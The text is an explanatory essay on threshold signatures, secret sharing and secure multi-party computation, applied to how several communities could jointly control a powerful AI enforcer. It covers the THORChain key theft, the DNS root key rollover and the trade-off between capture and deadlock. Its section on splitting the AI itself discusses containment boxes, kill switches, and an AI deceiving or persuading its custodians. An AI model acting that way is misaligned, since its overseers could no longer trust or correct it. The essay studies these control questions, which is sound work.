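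If signing requires five of nine keyholders, the attack takes five conspirators, who could sign anything anyway. Only three are needed if the threshold is seven of nine, even though that sounds safer. Communities that want a high threshold should therefore make each contributor prove that it knows the secret behind its public value, because a cheater does not know it.

### Changing the shares but keeping the key

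A thief can collect k shares over the whole life of the key, robbing one community this year and another in ten years. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) proposed that the holders regularly replace all the shares without changing the secret. Each holder deals out values from a new random curve that crosses the axis at zero, and everyone adds the new values to their old share. The combined curve changes everywhere except at the axis, where the secret is.

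Suppose the five new curves in the toy league add up to 6x + 3x². The combined curve becomes 7 + 10x + 8x², and the shares change as follows:

| Community | Old share | Amount added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| 3 | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 28 | 12 | 9 |

A thief who stole the shares of communities 1 and 3 before the refresh, and community 5's share after it, has the numbers 16, 2 and 9. Combining them with the usual weights gives 27, which is wrong, and every candidate secret is still equally likely. To learn the key, he needs three shares from the same period. In an example from Herzberg and colleagues, a secret has to last five years and the holders refresh their shares every week, so the thief has one week instead of five years to break into enough places.

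The guarantee holds only if a minority of holders are corrupted in any period and somebody can expel an intruder, for example by reinstalling the machine. A holder whom the thief controls during a refresh counts as corrupted in both the period before and the period after. The holders also need to renew the keys they use to authenticate messages to each other. Otherwise a thief who has left a community's computer can keep impersonating that community.

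The same technique can restore a lost share. If fire destroys community 2's records, the others can jointly compute the height of the curve at 2 and send it to community 2 without revealing their own shares or learning the restored one.

### New holders, and old ones who remember

Communities will presumably join, split and dissolve, so shares will sometimes have to move to new holders. Suppose communities 1, 3 and 5 in the toy league want to pass the key to a new group of seven in which any four can sign. As aragirtas explains in a report for the developers of shared Ethereum validators, each old holder treats its share as a secret and deals sub-shares of it to the new group. The original secret is a weighted sum of the old shares, so each new member applies the same weights to the three sub-shares it receives and adds them up. The results lie on a new curve that also crosses the axis at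 7. Maram, Zhang and colleagues designed CHURP, a version for groups whose membership changes constantly, and it can also change the threshold.

All of this relies on the old holders erasing their old shares. If communities 1, 3 and 5 secretly keep 16, 2 and 28, they can still compute the key, 7, after any number of refreshes and transfers, because the key has never changed. Their three old shares are enough to sign even if the current rule requires seven new ones. Since copying a number leaves no trace, no holder can prove that they haven't kept a copy.

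The only complete solution is to create a new key and have the gate reject the old one, which gives up part of the advantage of a single lasting public key. The corresponding step is simpler in a multisignature because the gate only has to delete a departing community's public key from its list, and whatever the community kept is useless from then on.

### Keys meant to last for centuries

The enforcer might outlive everyone who helped create its first key, and over that time small failures to erase old shares add up. Suppose that nine communities refresh their shares once a year, and that each independently has a one-in-ten chance of failing to erase its old share. The chance that at least five old shares survive a given year's refresh is about 0.09 percent, but the chance that this happens at least once in 300 years is about 23 percent. A thief would still have to find the surviving shares,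 but the independence assumption is probably optimistic, because an automatic backup system could preserve every share a community ever held. Weekly refreshes would give a thief less time to break in, but they would create 52 times as many sets of old shares to erase.

Refreshing shares can also expose the secret to eavesdroppers. Brendel and Demirel's *Efficient Proactive Secret Sharing* discusses medical records that may have to stay secret for 100 years. The holders send each other encrypted sub-shares at every refresh. Somebody who records this traffic can wait until the encryption becomes breakable, then read enough sub-shares to reconstruct the secret without stealing any holder's share. One-time pads, which use a fresh random key as long as the message, would prevent this, but the holders need a secure way to exchange the pads. Brendel and Demirel note that in practice this has mostly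 meant disks carried by trusted couriers or in diplomatic pouches.

A signing key is somewhat easier to protect than a medical record, because an old key is harmless once no gate accepts it. For the enforcer, it therefore seems wiser to plan to replace the key, and eventually the type of cryptography, than to keep one key secret for centuries.

### The internet's root key

The keepers of the internet's root key handle the dealer problem without DKG. The domain name system translates names into network addresses, and a chain of signatures starting from a single root key lets computers check that the answers are genuine. ICANN, the organization that coordinates domain names, manages this key through a body called IANA. In a guarded room with witnesses and cameras, IANA generates the whole key inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device built to use a key without releasing it.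 At least three of seven volunteers from outside ICANN must be present with their credentials before the staff can use the device.

The threshold here controls access to the machine, while the key is whole. The witnesses can check that everyone follows the script, but they can't see into the chip, so they have to trust its manufacturer. With DKG, the participants don't have to trust any single device with the key, but they have to rely on far more complicated software. Witnesses would be useful there too, for instance to confirm that nine delegations brought nine separately prepared machines.

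Replacing the root key has been slow. Operators first signed the root in 2010, and the key's nominal lifetime is five years, according to APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026), but they did not replace it until October 2018. The second replacement has just happened. ICANN explains that an upgrade to new hardware modules required a new key. IANA published that key on its website in July 2024 and introduced it into the root zone in January 2025.

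Computers that follow the automatic update procedure must see a new key for 30 days before they trust it. The new key is signed with the old one, so a thief who has the old key could try to introduce his own. The delay gives the rightful owner time to notice. The enforcer's gate could use a similar waiting period whenever a quorum signs a change of key.

ICANN switched to the new key on 11 October 2026. In *Key change*, Branscombe (2026) had predicted that most people would never notice, unless AI-written code had set up its own configuration of the domain name system. ICANN declared the change complete four days after the switch, although some systems were reportedly affected (JPRS, *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*, 2026). The old key is due to be revoked in January 2027. One gate should be much easier to update than computers all over the world, but it would also need an overlap between the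 old and new keys and a plan in case the new one fails.

This replacement changed the key but kept the algorithm, RSA, which the root has used since 2010. Earlier in the year, ICANN (2026) had consulted the public on moving to an elliptic-curve scheme. A large quantum computer could break that scheme too, so the root will presumably need at least one further change of algorithm.

### One validator against a threshold of two thirds

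THORChain, a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies, is the clearest recent example of how jointly held keys can fail. It keeps its money in vaults, and the computers that run the network, called validators, jointly hold the key to each vault. About two thirds of a vault's validators, for example 12 of 18, must take part in a signature. In May 2026 a single validator obtained the whole key to one of the five vaults and took about $10 million.

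Anyone who deposits enough money can become a THORChain validator. According to THORChain's timeline, the attacker's machine joined on 13 May and the vault was empty on 15 May. During setup, each validator publishes an encryption key that the others later use to calculate with encrypted numbers. The attacker published a malformed key that looked normal, but each time another validator used it in a signing round, it leaked a small piece of that validator's share of the private key. The attacker deliberately made signing rounds fail 864 times over two and a half days, collecting a little more each time. Eventually he could compute the whole private key and sign alone, and his signatures were indistinguishable from genuine ones.

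Three safeguards in the signing software had failed. The software did not verify that a validator's encryption key had the required structure. Each validator was supposed to prove that its encrypted number was within the permitted range, but the software did not properly tie that proof to the number actually sent. A random value meant to hide sensitive data was too small to do so.

Each flaw looked minor by itself. Researchers had described such malformed keys in 2023, but the known attack had only about a 1 in 131,000 chance of extracting anything useful in a given session, so it would have needed millions of attempts. No one had publicly described how the other two flaws could make it fast and reliable. The library that THORChain had copied from the cryptocurrency company Binance already contained fixes for all three, two from 2023 and one from 2024, but its maintainers had presented them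 as separate small improvements. THORChain's security team reviewed the flaws and saw no need for an emergency upgrade. It was already planning to replace the whole signing scheme, and changing cryptographic code carries its own risks. Rekt News' *THORChain* quotes a harsher view, that the software was about three years and at least two major security releases behind.

THORChain's later technical report concluded that repairing any one of the three flaws would have stopped the theft. This supports fixing small defects in a gate promptly, even when nobody can say how an attacker would use them. When the team tried to reproduce the attack, two cryptographers had to work around the clock, even though they knew where to look and had help from the most advanced AI models available.

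The other safeguards did little to prevent the loss. THORChain normally replaces its vault keys about every three days, but the attacker finished within one such period. Validators refuse to sign a payment that would leave a vault short of funds, but the attacker no longer needed them to sign. Automatic checks detected the loss within minutes. They and the validators then halted the network, and the other four vaults stayed intact. A single validator was responsible for a hugely disproportionate share of the failed signing rounds, which could have revealed the attack earlier, but nobody was counting failures by validator. For the enforcer, this suggests that limits on what a command may do should sit in the gate, because a limit that depends on signers refusing stops working once someone can sign without them.

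THORChain has patched the three flaws and now intends to monitor failed rounds and move to a mathematically simpler scheme. It is also considering vaults that require two signatures from keys protected by different kinds of cryptography, much like Bernstein's pairing of post-quantum and elliptic-curve signatures. The theft gives some support to this idea, because THORChain's keys for Solana and similar currencies use another signature scheme and were never exposed. However, a fault in either scheme could block all payments, and a second key adds little protection against theft of key shares if the same validators hold the shares of both keys on the same machines.

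### What an audit of resharing software found

Charon is a program from the company Obol that lets several operators jointly run a validator on the Ethereum blockchain. It uses Pedersen's protocol to create the key shares, and new, experimental commands let a group add, remove or replace operators without changing the public key. This is close to what a league of communities would need. *DV Labs Charon Pedersen DKG* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, lists nine problems in this software, six of medium severity, two low and one informational.

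Several of them concern steps that look trivial on paper. When a group replaced all its operators at once, the new shares were invalid. New operators did not check the public commitments during resharing. In the toy league, that check protects community 2 from a wrong value. The software also reused numbers that should have been unique to each session, so an attacker could replay old messages. Obol's *Unlocking Cluster Mutability* reports that the developers fixed all nine before moving the commands out of the experimental stage.

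Sigma Prime's *Obol Charon* (2023) had found 21 problems in an earlier version, seven of them high or critical. The comparison is encouraging, but the two audits covered different code, and the second took only two engineer-weeks. In 2023 the key-generation code did not confirm that a message came from its supposed sender. In 2026 the auditors found a similar gap in another part of the program, though they rated it merely informational.

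Charon's procedure for replacing shares is more fragile than the theory behind it. The 1995 refresh protocol works even if a minority of holders stay away or cheat, but Obol's instructions for replacing all the shares require every operator to take part and to switch to the new shares at about the same time. In a league that used this procedure, one hostile community could keep everyone's old shares in force by refusing to take part.

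## Secure multi-party computation: deciding jointly and running the enforcer jointly

FROST and distributed key generation are special cases of secure multi-party computation (MPC), in which several parties compute a result from private inputs and learn only the result. In FROST, the inputs are key shares and the result is a signature. Parties using MPC could compute anything a computer can, such as the outcome of a secret ballot or, at least in principle, the enforcer's next decision.

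Cryptographers define the security of a multi-party computation by comparison with an imaginary outsider whom everyone trusts. Each party privately gives her its input, and she computes the agreed function and reveals only the result. A protocol is secure if a cheater can learn no more, and influence the result no more, than he could by dealing with her. *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026), a forum post on containing dangerous AI, expresses the privacy requirement in terms of beliefs. Each participant's beliefs about the others' secrets should change exactly as they would have if everyone had sent their secrets to the outsider. She doesn't check whether the inputs are true or the function is sensible, so a secure protocol doesn't guarantee either.

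### Adding up three secret votes

Suppose three communities vote on a blockade, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and want to learn only the total. All arithmetic is modulo 11. Each community splits its vote into three random shares that add up to the vote, keeps one and sends one to each of the others.

| Voter | Vote | Share for community 1 | Share for community 2 | Share for community 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
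| Community 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Community 2 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Community 3 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Sum modulo 11 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 9 |

Each community adds up the shares it holds and publishes the sum. The three sums, 5, 10 and 9, add up to 24, which is 2 modulo 11, so there were two yes votes. Community 2 learned nothing about community 1's vote from the 9 it received, because a 9 was equally likely whether community 1 had voted yes or no.

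The total can reveal individual votes. Community 2 voted no, so it knows from the total that both of the others voted yes. The imaginary outsider would have leaked the same information by announcing the total, so this doesn't count against the protocol, but a ballot among very few voters is never very secret.

A more serious problem is that community 1 could split the number 5 instead of 1 and cast five votes unnoticed. To prevent this, the communities need to check that each vote x is either 0 or 1 without revealing which. They can do this by multiplying x by x − 1, which gives 0 modulo 11 only for those two values.

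### Why multiplication needs messages

To add up votes, each community could add the shares it holds. Multiplication is harder. When two numbers are each split into three shares, their product has nine terms, and six of them combine shares held by different communities. No community can compute those six terms alone, and pooling the shares would reveal the numbers.

A common solution, which Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026), in *Beyond Latency*, include in their overview of MPC, is to prepare some random numbers in advance. The communities create shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c, without anyone knowing the numbers themselves. Suppose these are 5, 2 and 10. To check community 1's vote, the communities need to multiply x = 1 by y = x − 1 = 0. They publish their shares of x − a and y − b, which reveals that these differences are 7 and 9. Since a and b are random and secret,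 the differences tell nobody anything about the vote. The product is then

c + 7b + 9a + 7 × 9 = 10 + 14 + 45 + 63 = 132,

which is 0 modulo 11, so the vote is valid. No one has to know a, b or c to do this, because each community can compute a share of the answer from its own shares of the three numbers. If community 1 had voted 5, the result would have been 5 × 4 = 20, or 9 modulo 11, and the others would have rejected the vote.

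Every multiplication of two secrets requires an exchange of messages like this. Multiplications that don't depend on each other can share an exchange, but one that needs the result of another has to wait for it. Any computation of fixed size can be built from additions and multiplications, so MPC can in principle perform it. However, MPC can tolerate only a limited number of dishonest participants.

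### How many cheaters a protocol can survive

In 1988 Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson proved the classic result on how many dishonest parties a joint computation can tolerate, and David Chaum, Claude Crépeau and Ivan Damgård independently found a similar one. Ben-Or and colleagues assumed that every pair of parties has a private channel, and required perfect security even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. If the dishonest parties pool what they know but otherwise follow the protocol, the group can securely compute any function as long as fewer than half of its members are dishonest. If the dishonest parties may also send false messages, the limit is fewer than a third. Nine communities can therefore tolerate four dishonest members that follow the protocol, but only two that may break it.

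Both limits come from counting points on curves. For four snoopers to learn nothing, each secret must be hidden in a curve of degree 4. Multiplying the heights of two such curves gives points on a curve of degree 8. Determining that curve takes nine points, and the league has exactly nine. Five snoopers would require eleven. Handling false messages takes more points, because recovering a curve of degree t when t of the points may be wrong takes 3t + 1 points, which is seven for two cheaters and ten for three.

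Later protocols can tolerate any minority of cheaters, which here means four, if the parties can also broadcast messages that everyone is sure to receive identically and they accept a tiny chance of error. With unproved computational assumptions like those behind signatures, a party's secrets can stay private even if all the others cheat. But the parties then lose fairness, the guarantee that either everyone gets the result or no one does.

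In the vote, for example, Community 3 could wait until the others had published 5 and 10, work out the total, and refuse to publish its own 9. The parties can reduce this advantage by revealing the result a little at a time over many rounds, but Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that they can't remove it entirely. He considered two parties who want to toss a fair coin by exchanging messages. In any protocol with r rounds, one of them can bias the coin by an amount at least proportional to 1/r by quitting at the right moment. This is because each party must always have a fallback answer in case the other quits. The two fallback answers are unrelated at the start and agree at the end, so at some step one party must be noticeably ahead of the other.

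The same impossibility holds for larger groups if half or more of the members may cheat. Some functions can still be computed fairly, but no method works for all functions. A high threshold can also break fairness when cheaters are in the minority. If it takes seven of nine shares to reveal a result, three communities can wait for the other six to publish theirs, then read the result while the other six remain one share short.

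### Signing jointly

Joint signing is the most established use of MPC for controlling commands. How hard it is depends on the signature scheme. FROST is fast because a Schnorr signature needs only sums of secrets. Bitcoin's older signature scheme requires multiplying secrets, so THORChain's validators had to calculate with encrypted numbers, and the attacker got in through that part of the software. Hash-based signatures such as SLH-DSA are harder still. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) points out that the holders would have to compute the hash function inside MPC, which would take too much computation to be practical. But a large quantum computer would break the signatures that are easiest to compute jointly.

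### Checking a command against a secret ballot or policy

The communities could also use MPC before a command is signed. Nine communities might vote in secret, and the protocol would produce a signature only if at least five voted yes. That would protect small communities from revenge, but it would also make communities less accountable for their votes.

The policy could be secret as well. Suppose the communities limit how much force they can order in a month. An MPC protocol could keep the running total in shares and reject any command that would push it over the limit, without revealing to a would-be raider how much force was left.

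Porechna's "dual gate", published in July 2026, is a step in this direction. She designed it for companies that look after digital assets. Each member who approves an operation signs it with an ordinary key, and the members also jointly produce a one-time seal. To prepare a seal, they create two secret numbers, k₁ and k₂, and each member receives a share of both. The gate stores only a hash of each member's shares. The seal for an operation is k₁x + k₂, where x is a number computed by hashing the operation.

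In the toy league of five communities, where any three can act, let k₁ be 7, k₂ be 12 and x be 3. The seal is 7 × 3 + 12 = 33, which is 2 modulo 31. Community 1 has the shares 16 and 6, so it computes 16 × 3 + 6 = 54, which is 23 modulo 31. Communities 3 and 5 get 27 and 1 in the same way. With the weights 29, 22 and 12 from before, the weighted sum of the three results is 2 modulo 31, which matches the seal. Each pair of secrets can serve for only one operation because each community also reveals its two shares, so that the gate can compare them with the stored hashes.

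A thief who steals enough signing keys to form a quorum can pass any gate that only counts signatures, but not this one, because he lacks the shares. The exception is when the members whose keys he stole have already approved some operation using the current pair of secrets and the gate has not yet accepted it. Their shares are then public, and the thief can attach them to an operation of his own. Porechna advises freezing such pairs as soon as anyone discovers a theft.

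In this simplest version, the added safety comes from requiring a second secret stored somewhere else, so a community that kept its signing key and its shares on the same computer would gain little. The design improves on the older one-time authentication methods from which the seal is adapted, because the gate holds only hashes and public keys and so has no secret for the enforcer to steal. But its security is no longer unconditional, because it depends on the hash function and the signature scheme.

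The evidence for the dual gate consists of proofs and a small demonstration program with quorums of two of three and three of five. The proofs assume the attacker chooses victims in advance. Porechna also suggests richer policies, including secret running totals and thresholds that rise with the stakes, but each would need its own proof of correctness. Bribing or coercing a full quorum defeats the dual gate just as it defeats a plain multisignature.

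### Splitting the AI itself

The most ambitious use of MPC would remove the need for a separate gate. An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. If the communities held the weights only as shares, the enforcer could not run unless enough communities took part.

The idea goes back to *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), in which Paul Christiano suggested confining a dangerous AI by running it under fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Even an AI with no internet connection might influence the world through the heat or radio waves its computer gives off. Christiano argued that encryption would rule this out, because any detectable effect would let an observer tell the AI apart from a harmless program, and the encryption makes that infeasible. An automatic test would examine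 the AI's encrypted answer, and only an answer that passed would be decrypted.

Christiano's main caveat was that the test must leave the AI too little room to do harm through its answer. He had in mind an AI that designs a provably friendly successor. One commenter thought people were very unlikely to learn to verify a mind built by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a friendly one themselves. The enforcer is an even harder case because it must watch harbours and direct ships, and an automatic test could not easily certify its constant stream of orders as harmless.

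Somebody also has to hold the decryption key. *Does FHE deserve this much attention?*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, says that many blockchain systems built on homomorphic encryption still rely on an MPC committee to do this. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a forum proposal, would make the committee the main safeguard. Any m of n custodians could pass text to and from an encrypted AI. If it misbehaved, the custodians would destroy enough key shares to make a quorum impossible, which would take five shares if the quorum were five of nine.

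The proposal lists its weaknesses, including the enormous amount of computation required, the bottleneck of sending every question and answer through the custodians, and the difficulty of recognizing bad behaviour. One respondent argued that a shutdown switch in the server room, with keys for several people, would achieve nearly the same thing, and that the AI could persuade everyone that it was benevolent. The proposer answered that encryption, unlike a switch, also makes stolen weights useless. Both arguments seem right. Destroying the enforcer's key would also leave every community without protection, perhaps permanently.

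*FHE Can't Save Us* (2024) makes a different objection, that whoever controls the keys to an encrypted superintelligence has a dangerous amount of power. It considers using MPC to divide both the keys and the computation among nations, but estimates that this would multiply the already huge computational overhead of homomorphic encryption by about 100. *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* responds that MPC can replace the encryption instead of being added to it. Three computers each hold one share of the program, and the security doesn't rely on any computational assumption. The demonstration ran a large pattern in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, at about a third of its normal speed. But all three "computers" were lists on a single machine, so messages took no time, and the simple version of the protocol assumes that every participant follows the rules. Any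 two of the three could pool their shares and read the whole program.

Ben Goertzel's *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* (2026) proposes using MPC to make an AI network harder to copy. Goertzel is building a decentralized AI network and worries that someone could copy part of it, strip out its beneficial goals and run the rest. He would split only the component that chooses the next step of reasoning, which he considers the hardest to replace. The network's computers would evaluate that component by MPC and reveal only the chosen step, while ordinary software did everything else at full speed. Instead of just copying a file, a thief would have to corrupt a large coalition, rebuild the component, or train an imitation by watching what the network does.

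Goertzel worries most about imitation attacks, and he proposes limiting and monitoring queries to slow them. He also admits that a single debugging log could expose the whole component, and that a quorum gives no protection if an attacker can create its members. The mathematics is at an early stage, and he reports no measurements. The saving from protecting only part of the system also depends on the rest being fairly harmless without that part, which would need to be shown for each design.

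### What it costs to run a language model this way

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that run language models and similar networks under MPC, homomorphic encryption or both. The table gives its figures for generating one token (a word or part of a word). Ordinary software takes tens of milliseconds per token for a model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights).

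| System | Parties | Published, 7–13 billion parameters | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two and a dealer | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| PUMA | Three | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee | Two | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |

At PUMA's published speed, a 500-token order, about a page, would take 23 hours to write. An ordinary 70-billion-parameter model would write it in under a minute. MPC is still faster than homomorphic encryption, for which Das and colleagues report about 28 minutes per token for a single query in the smaller size range.

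Progress has been uneven. In 2023, PUMA became the first system to run a 7-billion-parameter model, at a speed that *From Models to Services* (2026) gives as about five minutes per token. SIGMA reached 13 billion parameters in 2024. No system with comparable protection has run a larger conventional model since, while the largest public models have passed a trillion parameters. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) made SIGMA's approach 1.24 to 1.5 times faster, which is useful but very small compared with a gap of three to five orders of magnitude.

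SIGMA's times also exclude preparation, when a dealer must distribute 255 to 419 gigabytes of single-use key material for each query. The projected amount for a 70-billion-parameter model is 1.4 terabytes. Nine communities that made their signing key without a dealer would have to trust one to use SIGMA.

The enforcer would face harder conditions than most of these tests. The tested systems typically involve two or three parties who follow the protocol, and FuseFSS treats the weights as public by default, whereas the communities would need the weights to be secret and would have to expect cheating. *MOZAIK* (2026), which analyses data from household devices, found that a protocol secure against cheaters could be up to 100,000 times slower than ordinary software. Distance adds to the delay. Huang and colleagues argue that parties who must not collude should not share a building, and they assume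 that a round trip between distant sites takes 70 milliseconds, compared with 0.02 on a local network. Better connections would only partly solve the problem, since *Federated Inference* (2026) measured slowdowns of 50 to 200 times on small networks even with no communication delay.

Purpose-built models can be much faster. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes a system in which two parties take under 10 milliseconds to predict whether a secret drug will bind to a known protein. The system uses public weights and keeps almost all the complicated operations away from the secret input. A simple rule about blockades might suit similar treatment, but a superintelligence probably wouldn't.

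Secure hardware is the faster alternative. Some modern processors keep a model encrypted in memory and prevent even the machine's owner from reading it. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites slowdowns of less than 7 percent, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports nearly normal speed after some tuning. The communities could split the key that unlocks such a machine, but the whole enforcer would sit in one place, and they would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever guards the building.

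If the communities mainly want to know that the operator is running the agreed model, they may not need secrecy. With *Maverick* (2026), a laptop can use a 400-billion-parameter model on somebody else's server at 7 to 15 tokens per second while checking the server's work. This check doesn't stop the operator from also running the model for himself.

Christiano himself appears to have written a later comment, under *AI Safety Bounty for Practical Homomorphic Encryption*, doubting that people would accept even a tenfold slowdown for this kind of containment. The commenter predicts that widely deployed AI systems will cause plenty of trouble before an AI used in such a limited way could transform anything. The computational overhead may well fall, particularly if AI systems discover better protocols, so it is worth asking what joint execution would achieve with no overhead.

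### Faithful computation of the wrong thing

Joint execution would make the enforcer much harder to steal. A burglar who copied one community's share of the weights would have only random numbers, and a group smaller than a quorum could not run the enforcer secretly. Training the enforcer, however, raises the same dealer problem as generating a signing key. Unless the training also took place under MPC, which would take far more computation, the developer once had all the weights and could have kept a copy.

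Taking part in the computation would not mean approving each of the enforcer's actions either. Humans cannot deliberate over every multiplication, so each community would leave its computer running automatically and consent only by not switching it off. Under a five-of-nine rule, five communities could still stop the enforcer. But unless the protocol also required them to sign the command for a particular blockade, they would have no more say over that blockade than if the enforcer ran on a single server.

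MPC guarantees only that the parties computed the function they agreed on, and even that guarantee is qualified, because encrypted and shared computations usually approximate the original model. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) reports a case in which the encrypted model's final internal state matched the original with a score of 0.9997, where 1 is exact agreement, and the model still chose the wrong token. An exact computation could do more harm than such an error. If the enforcer's weights lead it to deceive the communities, nine computers that follow the protocol will compute the deception without error. If five communities ask the enforcer to plan a raid on the other four, the protocol will also keep their request confidential.

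Goertzel makes the same point about his own design: "Non-forkability is not non-abusability." The answers are also useful only once they leave the protocol, and after that they can persuade people or activate machines that no key controls.

Secrecy may even make such problems harder to find, because researchers look for signs of deception partly by examining a model's internal activity, which joint execution hides from everyone. The communities could agree to run the inspectors' tests inside MPC too, but they would have to choose the tests in advance, and an inspector who noticed something odd would need a quorum's permission to look further.

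## Choosing the threshold: capture against deadlock

The higher the threshold k, the harder it is for an inspector, or anyone else, to get a quorum's permission. Raising k therefore makes it harder for the wrong people to command the enforcer, but it also makes it easier for a few holders to prevent anyone from commanding it.

### Who can command and who can block

Any k holders can issue a command, and any n − k + 1 can block one by refusing to sign, because fewer than k then remain. Under a five-of-nine rule, five communities can command and five can block, while a seven-of-nine rule takes seven to command and three to block. Each extra signature required for a command reduces the number of communities needed to block it by one.

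To issue a command, k holders have to agree on one text and sign it, but holders can block a command without coordinating. Three communities that have never spoken to each other can block a seven-of-nine command if one objects to it, another has lost its key and the third is busy with a flood. A thief who copies a key gains little power to block, since the owner can still sign, but a bribed or threatened holder can both sign bad commands and refuse to sign good ones.

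### The odds for nine communities

Let p be the chance that an attacker gains control of a given key during some period, say a year, and let q be the chance that a given holder is unavailable when the league needs a command. If the holders' misfortunes are independent, both risks follow the binomial distribution, which also gives the odds of getting at least k heads from n biased coins:

Chance of capture = the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

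Chance of deadlock = the sum, for j from n − k + 1 to n, of C(n, j) × qʲ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders from n. If p is 5 percent, the chance that an attacker controls exactly five of nine keys is 126 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95⁴, or 0.0000321. Adding the chances for six, seven, eight and nine keys gives 0.0000332, about one in 30,000. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds, with q set at 10 percent.

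| Signatures required | Holders who can block | Chance of capture | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1 in 120 | 0.0003% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 in 1,600 | 0.006% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 in 30,000 | 0.09% |
| 6 | 4 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.8% |
| 7 | 3 | 1 in 39 million | 5.3% |
| 8 | 2 | 1 in 3 billion | 22.5% |
| 9 | 1 | 1 in 510 billion | 61.3% |

Requiring eight signatures instead of five cuts the chance of capture to about three in ten billion, but more than a fifth of the time the league would be unable to act.

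The 5 and 10 percent are only illustrations, and the results are sensitive to them. Raising p to 10 percent would make capture under the five-of-nine rule 27 times as likely. Independence is an even bigger assumption. In 2022, thieves took five of the nine keys to Ronin, a cryptocurrency network, in one operation, and a war could silence several communities in the same week. The very small numbers in the table are therefore the least believable.

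### The cryptographers who lost a key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research, which runs the field's main conferences, had to repeat its 2025 election because decrypting the result required all three trustees. The association votes with Helios, an online system that adds up encrypted ballots and decrypts only the total. Each trustee held part of the decryption key. Requiring all three parts prevented any two trustees from colluding to read people's votes, but it also meant that one trustee's mistake could make the total impossible to decrypt.

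The IACR held a month-long vote to fill seven posts but could not decrypt the result, because one trustee, Moti Yung, had permanently lost his key. The second vote ran from 21 November to 20 December (IACR, 2025). Turner (2025), in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, reports that Yung resigned as trustee and that the association promised clearer written procedures and a two-of-three threshold. That threshold may have been hard to implement. A speaker on Security Cryptography Whatever's *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025) said that the voting system, Helios, did not yet support one, though modified versions apparently do.

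With the same illustrative odds as before, a three-of-three rule fails 27 percent of the time because too few trustees are available, while a two-of-three rule fails only 2.8 percent of the time. But the chance that an attacker controls enough keys rises from 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 140. Commenters on Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, noticed that under the two-of-three rule, two trustees can now do what the original design was supposed to prevent. One commenter proposed three of five instead, which stops two colluders and tolerates two lost keys. By the formulas, it beats two of three on both counts, with a 1 in 860 chance of capture and a 0.9 percent chance of deadlock. Adding holders can reduce both risks at once, provided that the new holders are as careful as the old ones and independent of them.

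The association lost only about a month because its members and bylaws existed outside the key system, so the members could vote again. A league that lost five of its nine keys would need a similar outside procedure for issuing new ones, and whoever ran that procedure could take over the enforcer without stealing any keys.

### Why no single threshold suits every command

Raising the threshold from k to k + 1 changes the outcome in only two situations. It prevents capture if an attacker controls exactly k keys, and it causes deadlock if exactly k holders are available. Dividing the chance of the second by the chance of the first shows how many times worse capture has to be than deadlock before the extra signature is worthwhile:

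((1 − q) / p)ᵏ × (q / (1 − p))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With the figures above and one command needed per year, going from four signatures to five makes sense if capture is at least 1.4 times as bad as deadlock. The ratio must be at least 232 to justify going from five to six, about 40,000 for six to seven, and almost 7 million for seven to eight.

Different commands fall in different parts of this range. If a fire is spreading between two islands and the enforcer needs permission to land, a blocked order could kill people within hours, while a fraudulent landing does limited harm. Five signatures, or even four, would be enough. An amendment to the right to leave can usually wait a year, but a fraudulent one could trap a generation, so seven signatures looks more reasonable. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but each step multiplies the required factor by 171, so even a rough guess narrows the choice.

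Wrongly stopping an operation is usually a smaller mistake than wrongly starting one, which is a reason to set a lower threshold for stopping. Suppose that any five of nine communities can order the blockade of the northern harbour and any three can cancel it. The blockade can begin quickly, but it can last only while at least seven communities tolerate it. In general, if any s of the n holders can cancel a command, at least n − s + 1 must tolerate it for it to continue. The five could sign the same order again an hour after it was cancelled, so renewing a cancelled command should require more signatures than the first attempt, perhaps seven.

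A low threshold for stopping the enforcer is dangerous if it also applies to the standing mandate. Three communities planning a raid could then order the enforcer to stop guarding the coast. It seems safer to let such a small group cancel only specific earlier commands, which leaves the ordinary protection in place.

Thresholds below a majority also allow contradictory orders. Under a four-of-nine rule, four communities could order the harbour closed while four others ordered it kept open. When k of n members must sign, any two quorums share at least 2k − n members, which is one under five of nine and five under seven of nine. If at least one shared member refuses to sign conflicting orders, the two orders can't both reach the threshold.

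### Always and never

Nuclear command involves the same trade-off at far higher stakes. The political scientist Peter Feaver called it the always/never dilemma, because the weapons should always work when a legitimate authority orders their use and never work otherwise.

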